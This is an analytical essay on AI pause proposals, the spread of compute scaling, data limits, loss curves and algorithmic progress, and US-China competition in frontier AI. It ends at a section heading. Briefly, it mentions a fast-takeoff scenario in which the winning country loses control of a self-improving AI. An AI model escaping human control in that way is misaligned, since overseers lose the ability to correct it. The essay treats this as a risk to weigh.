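For years, few people in AI safety campaigned against AI companies. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, tried to explain why on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was similar because people worried about safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI.

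Alexander feared that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt those most susceptible to it. If the three safety-minded laboratories slowed down, companies such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to do it in 2044, and whether China in 2048 would be better still if government regulation stopped Facebook as well. He had made up these dates, and he noted that a gap of thirty years might give safety researchers time to transform their field.

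Alexander also thought the case for breaking the alliance between AI companies and safety researchers was "pretty slim". The companies paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their latest models. A public fight could end that and turn other AI scientists against safety, as oil workers had turned against environmentalists.

Alexander's argument is strong against a boycott that only careful companies would heed, but weaker against laws that apply to all companies. He thought such laws might be possible within one country, perhaps with the support of large companies seeking to keep out competitors. He considered an agreement with China very hard, but when experts asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, he conceded that it might not be.

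Grace rejected the idea that asking for caution meant betraying AI researchers. Most of them don't want to destroy the world, and the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. She wrote that nobody has a right to endanger everyone else, so it is odd if cooperation always means the cautious side gives way. If people in AI safety felt too bound by friendship to campaign, others could do so instead.

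### Two open letters

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted OpenAI's own statement that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of compute, and replied, "That point is now." The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

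Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The total eventually reached 31,810. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk started a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

The failure shows that an appeal without penalties could not hold back companies competing for a new market. It is weak evidence about what a law or treaty could have done, since nobody tried one. Six months was also a short time to invent, agree on and audit safety rules for a technology that its makers don't understand, and the letter's signatories didn't say what should happen if the work was unfinished.

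The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, replaced the time limit with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The institute also listed Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

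In *Statement on Superintelligence*, the forum user plex (2025) shared the statement's text with effective altruists, and a commenter added results from a poll published alongside it. In the poll, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. This is some evidence against the idea that nobody could build a coalition for restraint. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree with a pollster. The statement also didn't specify who would enforce the ban or decide when scientists agreed, and developers went on building more capable models.

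### What a pause would have to overcome

One common reply to proposals like these is that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterward. Chipmakers would keep making faster chips, companies would keep buying them, and researchers would keep finding better methods on small models. When the pause ended, developers could jump straight to the models they would have built anyway. The world might gain hardly any time, and it would lose the models in between, which give researchers something to study and the public some warning.

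The scaling laws give a rough idea of the size of the jump. Suppose the compute available for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, as it did for much of the 2010s, and keeps growing during the pause. After six months a developer could use twice as much compute, which would lower the loss by about 3% under the 2020 law. After four years it could use 256 times as much, which would lower the loss by 24%, about the same as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Catch-up is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that ends suddenly, but only a minor one to the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

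Governments could reduce the problem by raising the limit on training in small steps. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips that they couldn't use for larger models, so less compute would accumulate. Better methods are harder to hold back, because researchers can test many of them cheaply.

Politicians most often reply by pointing to authoritarian rivals. The Soviet weapons programme shows that a government may sign a ban and secretly break it. But the American picture of China's aims may be wrong. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths to general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. This evidence covers what China is doing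 while it is behind, so it can't show what its leaders would do if America stopped. Grace notes that if China is all that keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that a small lead normally matters little, because a country two years behind still has AI, only slightly worse. The exception is a fast takeoff, in which an AI that reaches some threshold rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. The first country to get there might then win everything. But everyone Alexander knows who expects a fast takeoff also expects the winner to lose control of its AI, which would make winning worthless.

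Verifying a ban on dangerous AI would be difficult because, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station while it is still under construction. A ban that worked as well as nuclear regulation could still be inadequate, since a single illegal AI might endanger everyone, whereas one illegal power station adds a little to the total risk. Detection is easier if, as scaling laws suggest, a more capable model requires far more compute, because its developer then needs a huge building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. This advantage shrinks as better methods reduce the compute required.

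Any delay would also postpone the good that AI might do. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a very generous assumption, a year's delay would improve the average person's chance of survival if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. People in their eighties, who are several times more likely than average to die in any year, would need a larger reduction. Carlsmith, who puts the total risk above 10%, thinks that even entirely selfish people would probably do better to wait at least a few years. Someone who puts it below 1% would have little reason to wait. Grace adds that narrower AI systems could still help researchers find new medicines while superintelligence is delayed.

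## Whether scaling continued: data limits, reasoning models and better algorithms, 2024 to 2026

In autumn 2024, several news organisations reported that larger models were no longer bringing the gains their developers expected. The reports cast doubt on the first two steps of the argument from inevitability, which are that more compute will keep lowering the loss and that lower loss will keep bringing new abilities. Models have become far more capable since then. But for much of that time OpenAI's models improved with hardly any change in loss, and Anthropic now credits better methods more than larger training runs.

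### The "wall" of 2024

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected reports of delays and disappointing results at leading AI companies. Bloomberg had reported that an upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. According to The Information, OpenAI's Orion model improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google had not released a new large model for more than a year. Meanwhile, mid-sized models from Google and Anthropic were matching or beating the previous generation's largest models.

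SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, disputed the pessimistic interpretation. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved with scale as expected, and that Anthropic had kept the model back to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made commercial sense if Anthropic could transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, because a company would release only small models whether its large model had failed or it was using the large model privately.

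Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to start his own company, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told researchers at the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as they knew it would end, because computers kept getting faster but there was only one internet. He compared its text to a fossil fuel. He still expected AI to improve as developers turned to other methods, including text written by models and more computation when answering.

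OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not set benchmark records. It cost 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and many users struggled to notice the difference. Karpathy said it had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code is 0.876, about 4% below GPT-4's, but the 2020 law predicts a fall of 11% for ten times the compute. The comparison is rough because the law describes web text and GPT-4.5 may have used a different tokenizer. Still, it suggests that GPT-4.5 did improve on GPT-4 but cost more than OpenAI would have liked.

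### How much text is left

Sutskever's worry follows from the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer obeys the rule, N is D/20, and the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes

C ≈ 0.3D²

The amount of text required for training grows as the square root of compute. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 used, requires about 18 trillion tokens.

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower. It projected that developers would exhaust this text between 2026 and 2032. By the formula above, a single run that used all of it once would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 270 times as many as the run in the last paragraph. If compute grew fourfold each year, developers would reach that scale in about four years. They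 could run out of text sooner if they trained small models on extra text to make the models cheaper to use, or if much of the text was too poor in quality to improve a model.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeating text up to four times was almost as good as using an equivalent amount of new text. Further repeats helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

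Choosing better text seems to have helped more than improving model designs and training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly known training method and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while six years of better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They could not compare losses because the models had learned from different text, so they relied on noisier test scores. The experiment is also tiny by frontier laboratory standards. But it is evidence that companies were getting much more out of each token during the years when people worried about running out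 of text.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

In September 2024, two months before the press reports, OpenAI had previewed o1, a model that improved in another way. Earlier models could write out their reasoning if a user asked, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the reasoning that led to correct answers is made more likely. The model learns to try another approach when one fails, and it can use thousands of tokens on a hard problem before it answers.

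GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's charts for o1 looked like scaling laws. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the logarithm of the compute used to answer.

Outside measurements also point to faster progress around this time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several possible curves to four measures of progress, checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has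 sped up*, places the change in April 2024, five months before o1, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning models are only part of the explanation.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures each model by how long the hardest tasks it can do would take a human programmer. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was about 6 hours, 90 times as long as for GPT-4. The newest figures are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test.

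Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, which differs from the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on finding it. They measured how often a model solved problems that it had not trained on, and fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60% reaches 45% when C equals M, 57% with ten times as much compute, and 59.7% with a hundred times as much.

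A curve fitted to the earlier part of a 100,000 chip-hour run predicted the rest well. To this extent, reinforcement learning has become as predictable as pretraining. But the ceiling depended on the method and the model. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training procedure only made a model approach its ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling. They also found that a method that looked better in a short run could turn out worse in a long one. A developer near the ceiling therefore can't make much more progress on those problems by adding compute alone, and needs a better method, a better base model or new problems to train on.

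Ord argued in several essays in 2025 that these gains were expensive. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, raising o1's accuracy from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute when answering, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they had started with so little of it. Once it cost as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase would be very expensive. He also pointed out that a model can learn something from every token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning a verdict of right or wrong on a long chain of reasoning contains at most one bit of information.

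The running costs may matter more for the argument from inevitability. A developer pays for pretraining once, but it pays for reasoning with every answer. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to do a scientist's job, the same data centre can run only a hundredth as many copies. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes millions of copies, so an ability that is too expensive to run at that scale would not meet it for a while. Ord was probably right about the expense, but progress did not slow as he had expected. Developers kept finding cheaper methods, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve again.

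### OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2026

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 barely changed from GPT-4, at about 0.91, until early 2026, when they fell below 0.8 and then to about 0.76. Under the 2020 scaling law, going from 0.91 to 0.76 with the same methods would take nearly 40 times the compute, though the law's exponent may not apply to computer code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between fourfold and tenfold (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

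A forum user offers a mundane explanation, based on public evidence, in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and stock of chips kept growing. In about March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then enlarge its models quickly using compute it already had. Pachocki gives a similar account in a footnote, attributing the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI systems doing the research. He adds, however, that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

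If this is right, the steep rate of 2026 comes partly from progress that had built up earlier, and isn't by itself a reason to expect the rate to last. Pachocki expects another important change when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know which abilities will appear. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the 2026 rate, reaching that range would take about three or four months, but this estimate relies on less than a year of data.

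The flat stretch may also look worse than it was, because loss curves don't show price, and from 2023 to 2025 companies were making models cheaper as well as better. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower loss than Claude 3 Opus and sold for a fifth of the price.

Ord has raised a more basic doubt, that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text. He also mentions a concern that the company did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have the same total loss, but its average loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6%.

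An error of this kind could make the flat stretch look flatter, but it couldn't produce the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The test's small size is also less of a problem because every model was tested on the same text, so any oddities in it affected them all. It would be more serious if newer models had trained on more code resembling OpenAI's own, because their loss on this test would then fall without their becoming better at much else.

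Two other pieces of evidence make it unlikely that the whole drop in loss is an artifact. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began to arrive when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz objects that the lower loss may not have caused these results, because everything about the models was improving at the same time. The objection is fair, but the models clearly did improve. Anthropic's losses have also fallen in 2026, measured on different test text.

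Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published those losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying in part to Pachocki, who had suggested using loss to set limits on development. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives the figures from the charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, is at 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Between April and November the loss therefore fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate, whereas OpenAI's rate rose about sevenfold. Much of OpenAI's acceleration seems to be due to its own earlier troubles with pretraining.

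### The same loss and different abilities

Kaplan also compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The losses of the two companies come from different texts, so they are comparable only within each company:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
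| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for most of the gap. The figures also help explain the reception of GPT-4.5. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, a substantial gain for a model without reasoning, but it came out two months after o1, which scored even higher. Pretraining still worked, but customers had just seen a cheaper way to get a bigger improvement.

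In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch index nor a similar index kept by METR shows a matching jump, and it isn't clear why. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. OpenAI's models were getting better at this while their loss was flat, and these gains may have contributed less once the loss began to fall. The overall rate of progress could therefore have stayed steady.

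Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, but adds that as models approach the unknown minimum loss, smaller reductions should bring larger gains in ability. If he is right, the relation between loss and ability isn't constant even within pretraining. This evidence complicates the second step of the argument from inevitability but doesn't refute it. Lower loss has usually brought better models, but anyone who forecast abilities from loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

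### How quickly methods improve

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ in one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

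Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures, and the company has an interest in how people understand them. Two American state laws apply their rules for frontier developers to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. The disclosure therefore does not look like an attempt to escape regulation.

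An outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, similarly attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. In an influential 2024 study of pretraining, Ho and colleagues estimated that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the fall at about sixfold a year, using a statistical method that places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

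MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated catch-up progress at 16 to 60 times a year. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and identified the one that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model would look far more efficient next to them. The high figure may still correctly measure how quickly followers can match a wasteful leader, but it is much weaker evidence about progress at the frontier.

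The experiments by Patel and Han point the other way. If their two factors multiply, public methods and data became about 44 times more efficient in six years, which is only 1.9-fold a year. The estimates have very different consequences for anyone who hopes to limit AI by limiting compute:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models) | 1.9 times | 44 months |
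| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 7 months |

The last column is calculated from the yearly gain. With a sixfold gain each year, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations would require 10²⁵ after 15 months and 10²⁴ after another 15.

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that some methods help large models much more than small ones. The Transformer needed 6 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times less at 10¹⁷. The projected saving was 91-fold at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. Experiments on small models would then underestimate how much frontier models have gained from better methods. The same evidence suggests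 that a limit on compute would be more effective than the table implies, because developers below the limit would gain less from each new method.

### What better methods do to the premise

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws described what happens when a developer keeps the same methods and buys more compute. They made the argument from inevitability appealing because a company with enough money could follow a published formula and be nearly certain of the result. Algorithmic progress supports one part of this argument and weakens another.

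Better algorithms support the claim that nobody can stop everyone who might pay. If the compute needed for a given model falls sixfold each year, more and more organisations can afford it. A government that can monitor the ten largest data centres may later have to monitor a hundred, then thousands. A treaty could still delay powerful AI, but it would have to keep lowering its compute limits or also restrict research. This makes the coalition reading more plausible than it would be if only a huge, conspicuous training run could produce a dangerous model.

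But spending more doesn't produce better methods at a predictable rate. OpenAI had money, chips and some of the best researchers in the field, yet its pretraining losses barely improved for almost three years before its research succeeded. A company can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much its loss will fall if it buys ten times the compute and keeps its existing methods, but not to predict when somebody will find better methods. If particular groups of researchers produce many of the best ideas, it matters more whether those groups take part, and their rivals may not build the same systems nearly as fast without them.

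Anthropic acts as if its methods give it a lead worth protecting. When METR examined the pace of the company's research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic removed the details of what was driving that pace from the public report. McCandlish explained, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, that they were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic would have less reason to worry about this if it believed its competitors would soon find everything for themselves. But secrecy can only delay them, because researchers change employers and other groups often have the same idea, as the early history of scaling laws shows.

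Finding methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. On this model, limiting experiments as well as large training runs would slow the search for better methods. This would allow less progress than a limit on the final run alone, but inspectors would have to watch many small experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

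The distinction between buying compute and having ideas may not last. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. A company could then buy ideas by running more copies of its models, and money would again lead fairly directly to progress. That would restore much of the original argument's force, but companies whose models were good enough to do the research would benefit first.

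## Would others have built it as fast? Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Amodei claims that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". This is hard to test because no leading developer has ever left the field, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers can measure how long rivals take to match the leader's models, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much of the rivals' speed comes from having a leader to follow.

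### One company waits six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect using its own model of AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

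Six weeks is 42 days, so more than 90% of the delay disappears. The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one training run but continues its research, so the run that starts in January can use any better methods its researchers find in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The group's forecasters choose the model's settings by judgement, and the results are medians of very wide distributions, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

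The estimated delay of 2 to 3 days is small mainly because Anthropic itself keeps working. The estimate doesn't apply to a company that stopped all its research or closed, so it isn't proof that rivals would replace Anthropic.

The gap between companies is more relevant. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the second company is three months behind and keeps its present speed, powerful AI would arrive three months later if the leader disappeared.

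Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Rivals evidently kept advancing without a released Mythos to study. However, the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic continued developing models during those months.

Rivals also respond to each other. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too. If he is right, the second company is moving as fast as it is partly because of the leader, so a three-month gap between them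 understates how much the leader adds to the pace.

The single-actor reading of "regardless" still looks correct for any one American company. Powerful AI would probably arrive without that company, because several others have the money, the chips and models nearly as good. It is less certain that it would arrive nearly as fast. A delay of a few months is a reasonable guess if the other companies would keep their speed, but nobody has measured how fast they would go without the leader.

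### A whole country slows down

There is more evidence about Chinese developers, who are further behind and have much less compute. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It concluded that it was too pessimistic to assume, as many readers probably would, that China would carry on at the same rate and eventually take the lead.

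The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often use their best models privately for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The author therefore thinks the true lag is about two months longer.

According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute estimated that this advantage alone should give American companies a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months.

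The growth rates in the previous section give almost the same answer. Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and better methods make it three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. A developer with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute would be behind by

log 16 / log 12 ≈ 1.12 years

or a little over 13 months. If methods improve sixfold each year instead, the lag is only 10.5 months. This calculation also assumes that the follower gets every new method as soon as the leader does. A follower that had to find the methods itself, with much less compute for experiments, would be further behind.

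Chinese models are closer than 13 months partly because their developers practise distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, relying on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model. The rest of the calculation is short:

13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

This is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured, which suggests that the estimates are at least in the right range. But they agree less well if the true lag is nine months, as the ChinaTalk author believes. A 13-month advantage would then imply only four months of help from distillation, although the author suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from American work. Both beliefs can be right only if China would be more than 15 months behind without that work, which compute doesn't fully explain.

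### Why followers would slow down

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for the whole advantage of following. A cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. A developer a few months behind can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work. It can buy training data and practice problems for reinforcement learning at a fraction of what the leader paid, because after a few months their makers lower prices and sell to more customers. It may also steal models, read researchers' blog posts or pick up ideas at parties.

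Distillation depends most directly on the leader, because a follower can't train on the outputs of a model that doesn't exist. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new training material, and the gap between them might hardly change. The author thinks it could even grow. The delay would slow releases rather than research, so American companies would lose little of their technical lead.

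Limits on compute would set American companies back more. If they gave up half their compute, they would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months, which is roughly half the lead that Epoch AI measured. Giving up three quarters would set them back 6.5 months and erase nearly all of that lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The author expects they would, and concludes that American companies would lose a chunk of their lead but probably keep some of it.

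The AI Futures Project estimated in *How to pace the US frontier* that America's raw lead over China is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Taking the midpoint of that range, China would make six months of progress in a year, or half the present speed.

The time China needs to reach today's American frontier is not the same as the delay to powerful AI. Suppose that American companies would have built powerful AI in two years, that Chinese companies are seven months behind, and that the Americans stop. The table compares three assumptions about what happens next:

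| Chinese progress after an American halt | Months to match today's American frontier | Months to powerful AI | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the present speed | 7 | 31 | 7 |
| Loses 6.5 months once, then continues at the present speed | 13.5 | 37.5 | 13.5 |
| Falls permanently to half speed | 14 | 62 | 38 |

The two-year date is invented. China catches up almost equally soon in the second and third rows, and both roughly fit the AI Futures estimate of a year, but one delay is almost three times as long as the other. Losing the benefit of drafting delays followers only once if that benefit is a fixed head start, but if drafting speeds up all their progress, they stay slower for as long as they have nobody to follow. Existing estimates don't distinguish between these possibilities, because Chinese developers have always had someone ahead of them.

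Some object that Chinese companies use their compute more efficiently and would do well alone. DeepSeek and others have produced important innovations. ChinaTalk replies that American companies can run more experiments and have found many more innovations. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to discover better methods faster. This is a sound argument about averages, but a country needs only a few unusually good ideas to close a gap of several months.

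American companies are already trying to stop distillation. They hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If these measures keep working and distillation is worth 6.5 months, Chinese models should start to fall further behind. A lag that stayed at seven months despite working measures would be evidence that distillation mattered less than these estimates assume.

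But the measures may not keep working. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A follower can also train a model to program without seeing any hidden reasoning, by recording which files another model edits and which tests it runs, and then running the code to check it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

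Theft might matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. A slower American programme that used the time to improve security could therefore end up with a larger lead. The group wants AI development to slow down, which is a reason to check its estimates carefully. But Anthropic also says it delayed its training run partly to protect its models.

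These estimates suggest that the coalition reading depends on who belongs to the coalition. If only American companies and their government held back, powerful AI would probably still come. The AI Futures Project thinks they could gain about a year at most before China caught up, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. These estimates can't show whether China would sign such an agreement or keep it. If it wouldn't, the coalition reading is probably true, but powerful AI would still arrive later than it would without American restraint.

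### A leader that speeds itself up

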